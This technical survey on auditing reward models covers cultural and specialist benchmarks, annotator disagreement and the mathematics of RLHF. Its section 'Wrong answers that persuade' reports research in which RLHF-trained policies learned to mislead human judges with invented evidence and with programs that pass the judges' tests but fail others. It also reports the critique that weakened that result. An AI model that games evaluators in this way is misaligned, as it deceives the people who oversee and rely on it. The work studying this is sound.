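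There is some evidence that a reward model's CARB score predicts how well a policy trained against it will do on tests of cultural knowledge. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained the same Llama-based policy against each of 17 reward models. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the resulting policies' performance on these tests, while *M-RewardBench* scores explained less than 10%. However, GPT-4o helped write CARB's prompts and graded two of the three tests, so some of the agreement may come from GPT-4o's biases.

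### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A reward model can also do well on a cultural benchmark by using a shortcut, such as giving high scores to answers that name the right country. To test for this, Zhang, Chen and colleagues altered answers to 100 everyday-knowledge questions for each of the Arabic, Chinese and Spanish cultures. One alteration changed the cultural fact but kept the culture's name. The other three kept the fact but removed the culture's name, translated the answer or rephrased it. If a reward model's scores depend on the cultural content, they should change most when the fact changes.

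This was true of only three of the ten models they tested, the best conventional reward model and the two best judges. The scores of the other seven changed more in response to surface features. These seven relied on stand-in features, as in the two-feature example. The researchers later reduced the problem by training judges to write down cultural criteria before deciding.

Their decision to count the language of the answer as a surface feature is debatable, because someone who asks a question in Arabic has good reason to want the answer in Arabic. A lower score for an English reply could be correct. Replacing the fact and removing the culture's name are more informative changes, and an auditor can make both by hand on a few dozen answers.

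### Comparing scores with opinion surveys

Many questions about values have no answer that a benchmark could fairly mark as right. In earlier work, Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with the opinions of actual groups of people. The main source was 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys in the United States, with results for 60 demographic groups. Elle gave each reward model a question q with each possible answer c, and turned the scores into shares that add up to one:

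share of answer c = exp(r(q, c)) / sum of exp(r(q, c′)) over all answers c′

The next step was to measure how far the reward model's shares would have to move along the answer scale to match a group's opinions. Suppose a question has three ordered answers. The reward model's shares are 20%, 30% and 50%, and the group's are 50%, 30% and 20%. Matching them means moving 30% of the total two steps, from the third answer to the first, which is a distance of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The largest possible distance is 2, so the alignment is 1 − 0.6 / 2 = 0.7.

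The level of alignment depended mostly on the reward model. On data from PRISM, where the answers had no order and Elle used a different distance measure, alignment with the participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. But the seven models ranked the demographic groups in a similar order. On the Pew questions, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.67. The correlation was higher for income groups (0.91), political parties (0.83) and age groups (0.80), and lower for education levels (0.42) and ethnic groups (0.30).

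For citizenship the correlation was only 0.05, but this figure contains little information. If the only groups are citizens and non-citizens, two models rank them either in the same order (a correlation of 1) or in opposite orders (−1). Seven models form 21 pairs. If five models rank one group first and two rank the other first, 11 pairs agree and 10 disagree, so the average correlation is 1/21, or about 0.05.

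The reward models' scores were closest to the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education, and further from those of some religious groups and of people with strong political views. The models could produce this pattern without having learned Southern opinions. If a reward model's scores hardly differ between answers, every answer gets about the same share, so the model will seem close to any group whose members are evenly divided and far from any group whose members mostly agree. Several such models would rank the groups in the same order even if they had learned no opinions in common. An auditor can check for this by calculating how well equal shares match each group's opinions and comparing that ranking with the reward model's.

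Elle then tried to steer the reward models towards a group by describing a person from it, telling the model to answer as such a person, or adding a survey question and answer that identified the person's group. None of these methods reliably improved alignment with the group. The effect sizes were 0.06 to 0.15, and most models did better without the extra text. The results date mostly from the third quarter of 2024. In *RMGAP*, more recent reward models had some success in following a user's needs when the prompt described them, but those prompts asked for a style of answer, not a group's opinions. Scores for multiple-choice options may also differ from scores for a full reply on the same subject.

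### When two groups disagree about the right answer

Every accuracy figure depends on whose judgements count as correct. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied a case where two groups disagree. Americans, for instance, tend to associate convenience-store food with low quality, while people in mainland China see these stores as a source of fresh meals. The study tested AI image judges, not reward models, but the measurement problem is the same. Five American and five Chinese annotators, all familiar with both cultures, answered questions about 626 generated images of food, clothing and buildings on a five-point scale.

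The annotators within each group agreed well. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese. But the correlation between the two groups' ratings was −0.12, and the ratings differed by 1.77 points on average. Both groups recognised which culture each image came from, so they disagreed about how to judge the images.

The six AI judges' ratings were closer to the Chinese annotators' ratings, with an average error of 1.03 points, than to the Americans', with an average error of 1.37. Much of this difference came from the judges' leniency. They seldom gave a rating of 1 or 2, even to images that the Americans had rated that low. Since the Chinese annotators usually rated the disputed images higher than the Americans did, a lenient judge would match them better even if it had learned nothing about Chinese taste.

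Leniency did not fully explain the judges' ratings. When Lee and colleagues told the judges to answer as an American, their ratings moved towards the American ratings, but for images of Chinese subjects five of the six judges stayed closer to the Chinese ratings. Showing the judges five rated examples made this lean slightly stronger, even when the examples came from American annotators. Whether a judge's developer was American or Chinese made a difference of only about 0.1 points.

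Averaging over the two groups would hide a lean like this completely. Suppose two groups of equal size agree on 40% of preference pairs and disagree on the other 60%, and a reward model gets all the agreed pairs right. On a disputed pair, whichever answer it scores higher is right for one group and wrong for the other. Its average accuracy is therefore always

40% + 60% / 2 = 70%

If the model sides with the first group every time, its accuracy is 100% for that group and 40% for the other. If it sides with each group equally often, its accuracy is 70% for both. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for each group, which is the only way to distinguish these cases.

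It also helps to separate agreed items from disputed ones, as this study did. Both groups gave high ratings to 227 images and low ratings to 39, which left 360 disputed. A model's errors on the agreed items are wrong by both groups' standards. On the disputed items, an auditor can measure which group a model sides with, but no test can establish which group is right. A developer whose users are mostly in China could reasonably use the Chinese ratings as its standard. A developer that serves both countries with a single score per answer has to decide whose judgement to follow on each disputed item, and should publish that choice with the results.

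## Testing a reward model in specialist fields

Preference data can include plenty of comparisons of medical or legal answers and still have a gap in expertise, because the annotators may not have been able to tell a correct answer from a fluent wrong one. If two annotators disagree about whether a patient on warfarin can safely take ibuprofen, at least one of them is wrong, and asking more people with the same background won't show which. This differs from a cultural gap, where the data leaves out people whose tastes matter, and where two cultures can disagree about a wedding toast without either being mistaken.

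### What annotators reward when they cannot check an answer

Suppose annotators compare a correct answer with an incorrect one, and the correct answer is the better written of the two in half of the pairs. The annotators spot the error in 20% of pairs and otherwise pick the better-written answer. Then

share choosing the correct answer = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%

share choosing the better-written answer = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%

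A reward model trained on these comparisons would learn mostly about writing, which is a stand-in feature of the kind described earlier.

How much expertise matters depends on the task. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared experts' and crowdworkers' ratings of supportive conversations. In 48% of the conversations where the experts' median rating marked a reply as dismissive, at least one crowdworker read it as validating or understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. One such reading was enough for a conversation to count, so a typical crowdworker made this mistake less than 48% of the time.

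In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert labelled 120 TikTok comments as anti-immigrant or not, without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of the comments, but with a Qwen language model on only 75.8%. Lay annotators may be good enough when the text contains most of what they need to judge it, which is rarely true of a diagnosis.

### What specialist annotators add

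The obvious remedy is to hire specialists. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia dataset of 40,476 comparisons that used specialists for some subjects. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the science part and work experience in software engineering for the programming part. Three to five people judged each pair, and they could search the web but not consult a language model.

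Agreement was very high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.894 for science and 0.897 for programming, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Kappa was about the same, 0.896, for the general part, which did not require specialists. Wang's team calculated these figures after keeping only the three closest ratings for each pair and dropping pairs on which even those differed widely. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often specialists disagree.

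Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on different parts of the data, starting each from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested them on RM-Bench, which pairs better answers with worse ones and varies their length and formatting. The longer or more heavily formatted answer is the better one in easy pairs and the worse one in hard pairs.

| Training comparisons | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Programming questions |
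|---|---|---|---|
| Programming only | 94.0% | 52.2% | 65.5% |
| Science only | 90.6% | 70.1% | 68.5% |
| General, science and programming | 92.1% | 71.1% | 69.3% |

The reward model trained only on software engineers' comparisons was close to guessing when the worse answer looked more impressive. On programming questions, it did worse than the one trained on science. Wang's team suggests this is because it told the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmark scores programming answers only on correctness. The engineers weren't wrong to consider comments and style, since both matter in real software. But an auditor should check annotators' instructions as well as their qualifications, because experts' data can also train a reward model to favor style.

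### Legal answers

*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on Chinese legal tasks, from recalling statutes to drafting indictments. The researchers collected answers from about 30 language models, and legal annotators wrote rubrics based on reference answers. Rules or a language model scored the answers, and the researchers paired answers with clearly different scores. An annotator then checked each pair, and the researchers kept the 1,331 where the annotator agreed with the automatic scoring.

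In a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs, human annotators agreed with each other 79.2% of the time, or 83.9% excluding ties. The best judge was a prompted model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which picked the right answer in 86.9% of pairs. Conventional reward models did so in 62.6% to 78.1% of pairs.

Huang and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models are the most reliable legal judges and that trained reward models transfer less well. Much of the difference may come from size, however, because the best judges are probably far larger than the reward models. Their results for two 8-billion-parameter models give a different picture:

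| Model family | Language model as judge | Skywork-V2 reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 75.7% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 67.4% | 70.9% |

At this size, the trained reward models scored 2 to 4 points higher than the language models. The gap between Qwen and Llama was about 8 points before preference training and 7 points after. Qwen probably saw more Chinese text in pretraining, so the gap seems to come from what the base models knew about a field that the preference data barely covered. Comparing the language models with the reward models is inexact, because a language model judge sees both answers together and a reward model scores them one at a time.

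A language model specialised in law can still be a poor judge of some legal tasks. LegalOne-8B scored 83.5% on knowledge questions but only 54.8% on legal writing.

### Creative writing and the style a reader wants

In creative writing, expertise is partly a matter of taste. For *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025), 11 annotators with eight hours of training scored stories, poems, speeches and other texts from 0 to 3. The researchers had first removed texts with factual or serious grammatical errors. They built 1,800 pairs, two thirds in English and the rest in Chinese.

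Four conventional reward models averaged 52.7%, barely better than guessing. One reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. Reasoning alone doesn't explain this result, because two other models of the same type scored between 50.3% and 62.6%.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the 52.7% figure. Two of the four conventional models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which is probably a copying error. Ying and colleagues also don't report how often their annotators agreed. They required two of three annotators to prefer the same text, but with only two texts this always happens unless someone gives a tie. They also required a score gap of at least one point. One model predicted 81.8% of the labels, so they can't be mere noise, but without an agreement rate it is hard to tell how much of the other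 models' failure is due to the models rather than to noise in the labels.

A reward model can also fail when every answer is correct but readers want different styles. *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li's benchmark of four answers in different styles, varies formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. For mathematics and programming, they checked that the answers were correct by comparing results or running the code. On these reasoning tasks, the best conventional reward model picked the answer in the requested style 65.9% of the time from a pair and 42.0% from all four. A reward model that always scored the same style highest, whatever the request, would be right 25% of the time with four answers.

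Zhou and Li also tested three wordings of each request that meant the same thing. Across all subjects, this reward model ranked the four answers in the same order for all three wordings only 58% of the time. Language models wrote both the requests and the answers, so real users' wording might give different results. In a medical audit, the experts need to be told whether an answer is for a patient or a colleague, because otherwise their disagreements about the reader will look like disagreements about medicine.

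### Wrong answers that persuade

If annotators reward answers that sound right, reinforcement learning could teach a policy to produce such answers whether or not they are correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained policies to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, then gave people three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program.

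After RLHF, human judges accepted 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, but correctness hardly improved. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model made for the question-answering task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general one. For programs, where the policy was rewarded for passing two simple tests, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The policy had learned to invent more convincing evidence, and to write programs that passed the judges' own tests but failed others.

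Later work has weakened this result considerably. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) found that the original experiment's code cut the texts so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model was never given the texts. Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model, a newer Llama model, step-by-step reasoning and the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%.

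When they withheld the text again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little beyond guessing, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. Wen's team told them that it had limited the information deliberately, to reflect people who lack time to check a long document. The critique's experiments cover only one of the three set-ups and do not repeat the human study.

The original experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It is still relevant to specialist fields, because a reward model without access to the text is in much the same position as an annotator who doesn't know the medicine. Both can judge only whether an argument sounds good. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) gives another reason for caution about the claim about RLHF. Supervised training on persuasive text made a model better at changing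 people's attitudes, but preference training afterwards did not improve this further. The study measured attitude change, not whether people accepted wrong answers.

### Using expert agreement as a ceiling

An auditor can test for these problems by having several experts independently compare pairs of answers to prompts from the field. The prompts should come from the people who will use the system, and some pairs should include a plain correct answer and a polished wrong one. The auditor should measure how much the experts agree before looking at the reward model's scores.

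Suppose three cardiologists each compare two answers to 200 questions from patients. They are unanimous on 140 pairs and split two to one on 60. In a split, only one of the three possible pairings of cardiologists agrees, so the average agreement is

(140 × 1 + 60 × 1/3) / 200 = 80%

It is tempting to treat 80% as the best score a reward model could get, but that is too low. If each cardiologist independently picks the better answer with probability p, two of them agree with probability

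p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 80% when p is about 0.89. A perfect reward model would therefore match a single cardiologist 89% of the time. The majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.96

so the ceiling against the majority's choices is about 96%. If the reward model matches the majority on 140 of the 200 pairs, or 70%, it has covered (70 − 50) / (96 − 50), or about 43%, of the distance from guessing to the ceiling. With 80% as the ceiling, the figure would be a flattering 67%.

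The next step is to see where the errors fall:

| Type of pair | Pairs | Reward model matches the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, experts chose the longer answer | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| Unanimous, experts chose the shorter answer | 60 | 33 (55%) |
| Split | 60 | 35 (58%) |

The 35 errors on unanimous pairs are the most serious. In 27 of them, the experts preferred the shorter answer, which shows that this reward model mostly gives higher scores to longer answers. With only 60 pairs, the auditor can't distinguish 55% from guessing, but the difference between 55% and 90% is far too large to be chance.

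The same arithmetic explains why a model can agree with experts more than they agree with each other, as Claude did in law. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a medical example from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. Two to five physicians judged whether each answer met a given criterion. On a scale where 1 is perfect, physicians scored 0.672 against their colleagues, while Google's Gemma 4 scored 0.698 against the physicians. Gemma's higher score doesn't mean it is a better doctor, because a grader with fewer individual quirks than a typical physician can match physicians more often than they match one another.

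The 96% figure also holds only if the cardiologists err independently and every question is equally hard. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that experts labelling texts agreed 93% of the time where language models agreed, but only 60% where the models disagreed. At 60% agreement, the ceiling against a majority of three experts falls to about 81%. Agreement also varies with what the experts are judging. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rating emotional-support replies had a kappa of 0.80 for soothing but 0.40 for endorsing the user's view. An auditor should therefore calculate a separate ceiling for each kind of question.

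Some disagreements between experts aren't errors, because two schools of treatment may both be defensible. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats expert disagreement as something to study rather than noise to remove. When both views are defensible, the calculated ceiling has no clear meaning. It is safer to score each expert against the others, score the reward model against the same labels, and report the two figures side by side.

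### Where a program can check the answer

In some specialist work, as in programming, an automatic check can replace the learned reward. A program can recalculate a dose or compare a predicted prison sentence with the real one. Where a model still does the judging, a reference answer can help. When Huang and colleagues supplied one, GPT-5.2's accuracy on legal decisions rose from 78.9% to 93.9%. But for legal writing, where many different drafts can be good, two of the five judge models did worse with a reference.

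Medicine often falls between these cases. A program that looks for "myocardial infarction" would reject "heart attack". *RSIMed* (2026) therefore gives an exact match only 0.20 of a total reward of 1. Another 0.20 is for using the required format, 0.05 is for similarity to the reference, and a language model's judgements decide the remaining 0.55. A correct diagnosis in different words can still score almost 0.80. But because the judge's lowest grade is 1 out of 5, a correctly formatted answer that names the wrong disease gets at least 0.28.

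*MedUPS* (2026), which covers uncommon cases, uses a language model to grade answers on correctness, detail, completeness and whether the patient's record supports them. A wrong answer that invents no findings and has the right level of detail can earn 6 of the 14 points. The researchers did not test other weightings. The choice of judge also matters. In *MeditronFO*, Gemma's grades for one OpenAI model were 11.6 points above OpenAI's published score on the hardest part of HealthBench and 6.4 points below the published score on another part.

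A correct final answer can also rest on bad reasoning. *MedPRMBench* (2026) tests models that score each step of a medical argument. In its quantitative correctness category, a reward model trained for this purpose was right only 53.3% of the time.

Learned rewards are still useful for new questions that have no reference answer. *LexReward* (2026) scores legal answers on style, legal elements and the chain of reasoning, then trains reward models on the resulting preference pairs. These models can score a policy's answers without a reference, and each one improved the policy on the dimension it scored. A lawyer would still need to check whether the improved answers were better legal advice.

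## What reinforcement learning does with a flat or biased reward

Users see only the answers of a policy trained on the reward model's scores. How much a score changes the policy depends on how often the policy already gave each answer, so the same gap in the preference data can leave an existing tendency in place or strengthen it.

### From starting odds to final odds

Take a prompt with two plausible answers. When a user complains about a manager, answer A advises speaking to the manager frankly and answer B advises going through an older colleague. The policy starts by giving A 90% of the time. With p for the probability of A during training and p₀ for its starting value, the KL-penalised objective for this prompt is

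p · r(A) + (1 − p) · r(B) − β · [p · log(p / p₀) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p) / (1 − p₀))]

The first two terms are the average score, and β multiplies the penalty. This curve has a single peak, where its slope is zero:

r(A) − r(B) − β · [log(p / (1 − p)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀))] = 0

Since p / (1 − p) is the odds of A against B, rearranging gives

final odds = starting odds × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a short proof for any number of answers, so the formula applies to any two answers in a longer list. (Some papers, including the one by Christian and colleagues on inherited values, let β multiply the score instead, which reverses its meaning.)

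The starting odds here are 9 to 1, and the outcome depends on B's lead in score and on β:

| B's lead in score | β | Final odds, A to B | Final share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.85 | 0.1 | 1 to 546 | 0.2% |
| 0.85 | 1 | 3.8 to 1 | 79% |

When 70% of annotators prefer B, the Bradley-Terry loss gives B a lead of 0.85 over A. With β at 0.1, that lead is enough that the policy almost never chooses A, so a clear signal can override what the policy learned before. If the scores are tied, no signal overrides that earlier learning, and the policy keeps choosing A 90% of the time however long training continues.

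B becomes as likely as A when its reward lead equals β times the logarithm of the starting odds. With β at 0.1, that lead is 0.22. Even an answer that the policy gives once in a million tries needs a lead of only 1.4, about what the loss would produce if 80% of people preferred that answer. Rarity is a much larger obstacle in practice than the formula implies, because the policy has to produce an answer before training can reward it.

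Whether a reward counts as flat also depends on β. At OpenAI's setting of 0.02, a lead of 0.02 for B would reduce A to 77%. Small differences in reward between equally good answers therefore matter, and RewardBench 2 tests for them with 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". On these prompts, Malik and colleagues check whether the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right answers. A reward model built on Qwen scored 87.6 and one built on Llama scored 76.4. But a model can pass this test and still score "red" 0.1 above "green", which would multiply the odds of "red" over "green" by 2.7 at a β of 0.1 and by 148 at 0.02.

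### Bias that remains with a perfect reward model

In the last row of the table, the reward model matches people's preferences exactly. 70% of people prefer B, but the trained policy gives A 79% of the time. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this an algorithmic bias because it comes from the training objective and would remain even with unlimited data.

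When β is 1, the policy's final preferences are proportional to its starting preferences multiplied by people's preferences. This gives 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for A and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for B, so the policy chooses A 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) = 79% of the time. The result matches people's preferences only if the reference model gives all answers the same probability, which no language model does.

Choosing a different β does not solve the problem. For this prompt, a β of about 0.28 would bring B to 70%. If the policy had started at 50%, β would need to be 1. If it had started at 90%, no β would work, because B's higher score can only raise its share. A developer normally uses one β for all prompts, so the policy will stay too close to its starting probabilities on some and move too far toward the majority's choice on others.

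Xiao and colleagues also prove that the bias remains if a developer replaces the KL divergence with another measure from the same family (the f-divergences). Removing the penalty altogether is worse, because if 51% of people prefer one answer, the model then gets the highest average score by giving that answer every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that the pressure towards a single answer comes from maximising the expected score, and that the KL penalty only opposes it.

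Matching the split in people's preferences is not always the right goal. It is useful in an example from Xiao and colleagues, where a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish would want to know whether its customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. But someone who asks for a single piece of advice may be better served by always getting the more popular answer, and a model shouldn't repeat a factual error in 30% of its replies because 30% of annotators believed it. The example policy also fails when the goal is to give the more popular answer, since it mostly gives the less popular one.

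In the extreme case, the reference model gives one of two answers nearly all the probability, and the policy's answers don't reflect the preferences of people who prefer the other. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. To see how lopsided real models are, they sampled two answers to each prompt and compared their probabilities, using Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and OPT, an older Meta model, with 1.3 billion. In most pairs, one answer had nearly all the probability. The reward model's preferences between the same answers were much more even.

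This comparison probably overstates the problem. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so length has a huge effect, as Xiao and colleagues themselves suspect. If each token has a probability of one half, ten extra tokens make an answer 1,024 times less likely. Two replies that both recommend frankness could therefore have odds of a thousand to one. What matters to the user is the combined probability of all replies recommending frankness against all those recommending the older colleague, and that ratio can be far more balanced. (The odds formula also works for such groups, as long as the replies in a group have similar scores.)

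Xiao and colleagues propose another penalty that removes the bias in theory. A simpler response would be to lower β so that the policy reflects clear preferences. But *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that with a small β, the ideal policy may be one that a real network cannot represent. The optimiser then tends towards policies that repeat a few high-scoring answers. In the formula, equally good answers keep their relative odds at any β, but a real policy may stop producing many of them.

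### Accurate scores that teach slowly

The odds formula describes where training would end, but not how long it would take. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can be extremely slow even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly. The speed depends on reward variance, which measures how much the scores differ among the answers the policy is likely to give. This variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled answers.

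In the example with A and B, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × (lead)². A lead of 0.85 gives 0.065, and a lead of 0.02 gives 0.000036, about 1,800 times less. According to the theorem, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

The cube root of 1,800 is about 12, so this minimum time is about 12 times longer for the near-tie, and the actual time may be longer still. Low variance slows training because language models choose tokens through a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities, and the gradient of such models shrinks as the variance falls. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink too, which stops the gradient from recovering quickly.

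Accuracy does not appear in the theorem because it depends only on the order of the scores. A reward model that always scored the preferred response just 0.02 higher would have perfect accuracy on any benchmark of pairs, but a policy trained on it would improve slowly.

The variance of the reward also depends on the policy. If an answer scores 0.85 higher than the others but the policy gives it only once in 20,000 tries, the variance is about the same as if the answer scored 0.02 higher and the policy gave it once in ten. So a reward model that works well for training one policy may hardly affect another.

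To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used the scores of another reward model as the "true" reward in place of human judgement. They then trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback. They also made a perfectly accurate but flat reward by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. The table leaves out two of the mixtures:

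| Source of the reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100% |
| True scores, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the squeezed scores raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one learned reward model worked better than the true scores. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94. These correlations are based on only a handful of rewards, one of which was built to be accurate and flat, so the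 negative figure does not mean that accuracy is harmful.

Accuracy matters more as training goes on. With the learned reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall, because the policy began to exploit their errors. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance always raised that model's own scores the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise the most. The best of the four depended on the policy.

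A reward model can therefore pass every accuracy test for a culture or a specialist field and still leave the policy's behaviour there almost unchanged. A useful check for auditors is to sample several answers per prompt from the policy itself, score them with the reward model, and report the variance of the scores by topic. The scores have to be on a common scale, because doubling all of them quadruples the variance.

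### Answers that the policy never gives

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the policy writes. OpenAI's InstructGPT policies produced about eight answers per prompt. Suppose 300 of the prompts were about a topic where the policy gives an answer people would like only once in a thousand tries. Eight samples would have a 0.8% chance of including that answer, so it would appear for only two or three of the 300 prompts. Even if the reward model gave it the highest score, training would hardly be affected.

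Traditional answers are more common than this. The Community Alignment figures imply that a typical model gives one about 4% of the time, so about 28% of groups of eight answers would contain at least one. Still, the policy's narrow range keeps the contrast out of the preference data and later limits what reinforcement learning can reward.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how rare a behavior can be in the training data before reinforcement learning fails to reinforce it. They used small language models trained from scratch on 9 million text games. In these games a familiar tool usually works, such as a key for a chest, but sometimes the rule has changed and only another tool works, such as a hammer. After the key has failed twice, the hammer is more likely to work. The researchers controlled how often the training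 games showed this switch, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded winning.

Of the runs that used small groups of attempts, 9 of 10 learned the switch when it appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions in the games, but none of 90 runs learned it when it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer. In those 90 runs, training also cut the small probability the model had given the hammer by a quarter to a half, because the key usually worked and kept earning rewards. A rare but correct answer can therefore become rarer even when the reward is accurate.

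Before training, the researchers could predict which runs would succeed by counting the groups of attempts expected to include at least one win with the hammer. About 10 such groups gave a 10% chance of learning the switch, 35 gave 50%, and 80 gave 90%. No run had learned the switch before, but 15 of 20 did with four or eight times as much training, almost exactly as the count predicted. More attempts at the same problem helped much less than more groups. With the total number of attempts fixed, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

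These models had only about 10 million parameters and were trained with win-or-lose rewards and no KL penalty. A penalty would probably have slowed the loss of the rare action. Studies of larger models suggest the same conclusion, though researchers still disagree. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reviews work in which training on checkable problems made models more reliable at what they could already do. In one such study, problems that the trained model could solve but its base model could not, even with up to 1,024 attempts, made up only 0% to 1% of two mathematics benchmarks. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) finds in a theoretical analysis that the resources needed for learning stay manageable for answers to which the base model gives a reasonable probability.

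### When the score repeats the base model's leaning

So far, a tie has preserved the policy's habits. If the reward model also prefers what the base model finds likely, reinforcement learning makes those habits stronger. Suppose the score has two parts:

score = quality + α · log π₀(y | x)

Here π₀ is the reference model and α is the strength of the preference for likely answers. If A and B are equally good, A's lead in score is α · log 9. Putting this into the odds formula gives

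final odds = 9 × exp(α · log 9 / β) = 9^(1 + α/β)

When α equals β, the odds of A over B rise from 9:1 to 81:1, and A's share rises from 90% to about 99%. When α is twice β, the odds rise to 729:1. With β at 0.1, a reward lead of only 0.22 for A is enough to raise the odds from 9:1 to 81:1. If the answers differ in quality, the odds are also multiplied by exp(quality difference / β), so B can still win if its quality advantage is large enough.

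This formula comes from *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which uses it to explain why trained models keep telling the same joke. The paper traces α to the annotators. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and to judge easy-to-read text as more truthful. If annotators reward familiar text, the preference data is biased, and even a perfect reward model will reproduce that bias.

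To measure α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from the HelpSteer dataset in which annotators had rated both answers as equally correct. They tested whether the answer that a pretrained model found more likely also got the higher rating for helpfulness. They estimated α at 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5. An increase of one standard deviation in likelihood raised the odds of the higher rating by 42% to 47%. Across four other datasets and five pretrained models, the preferred answer was the more likely one in 52% to 62% of pairs. GPT-4 labelled one of those datasets, so not all of this evidence reflects human preferences.

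The α of 0.57 has to be rescaled before it goes into the formula, because the researchers estimated it from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, the average difference is a hundredth of the total, so the matching α is 0.0057. The odds then rise from 9 to 1 to about 10 to 1 with β at 0.1, and to about 17 to 1 with β at 0.02. Using 0.57 directly with β at 0.1 would give an exponent of 6.7 and odds of more than two million to one, which greatly overstates the amplification for answers of ordinary length.

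Part of the estimated α may reward quality rather than familiarity. Answers with the same correctness rating can differ in clarity, completeness and length, and a pretrained model may assign a higher probability to the clearer one.

α may also come from the base model. A reward model may favour likely answers because it started from a language model that assigns them high probability, whatever the annotators preferred. The agency and communion results fit this explanation, since the leanings in the scores matched those in the base models' probabilities. Malik and colleagues had reward models score full-length answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked their own base model's answers slightly higher than other reward models did, whichever preference data they were trained on. Neither study estimated α, so the size of the inherited part is unknown.

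If the reward model started from a different language model than the policy, its leaning need not match the policy's. The starting odds are then multiplied by the other model's odds, raised to the power α/β. With α equal to β and two equally good answers, the results are:

| Odds in the reward model's base model, A to B | Policy's final odds, A to B | Final share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1, like the policy's | 81 to 1 | 99% |
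| 1 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 1 to 9 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

A reward model from another family could therefore offset the policy's habit instead of strengthening it. This would only be luck, because the result still depends on two base models rather than on what anyone prefers.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that more data from the same annotators would not remove their preference for the familiar. It also notes that fine-tuned models do not always become repetitive, and that their answers can be more varied than the target, depending on the model and dataset.

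### Methods that magnify near-ties

Some training methods change the size of the scores before using them, and then a near-tie no longer has a small effect. In its original form, GRPO samples a group of answers to a prompt and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

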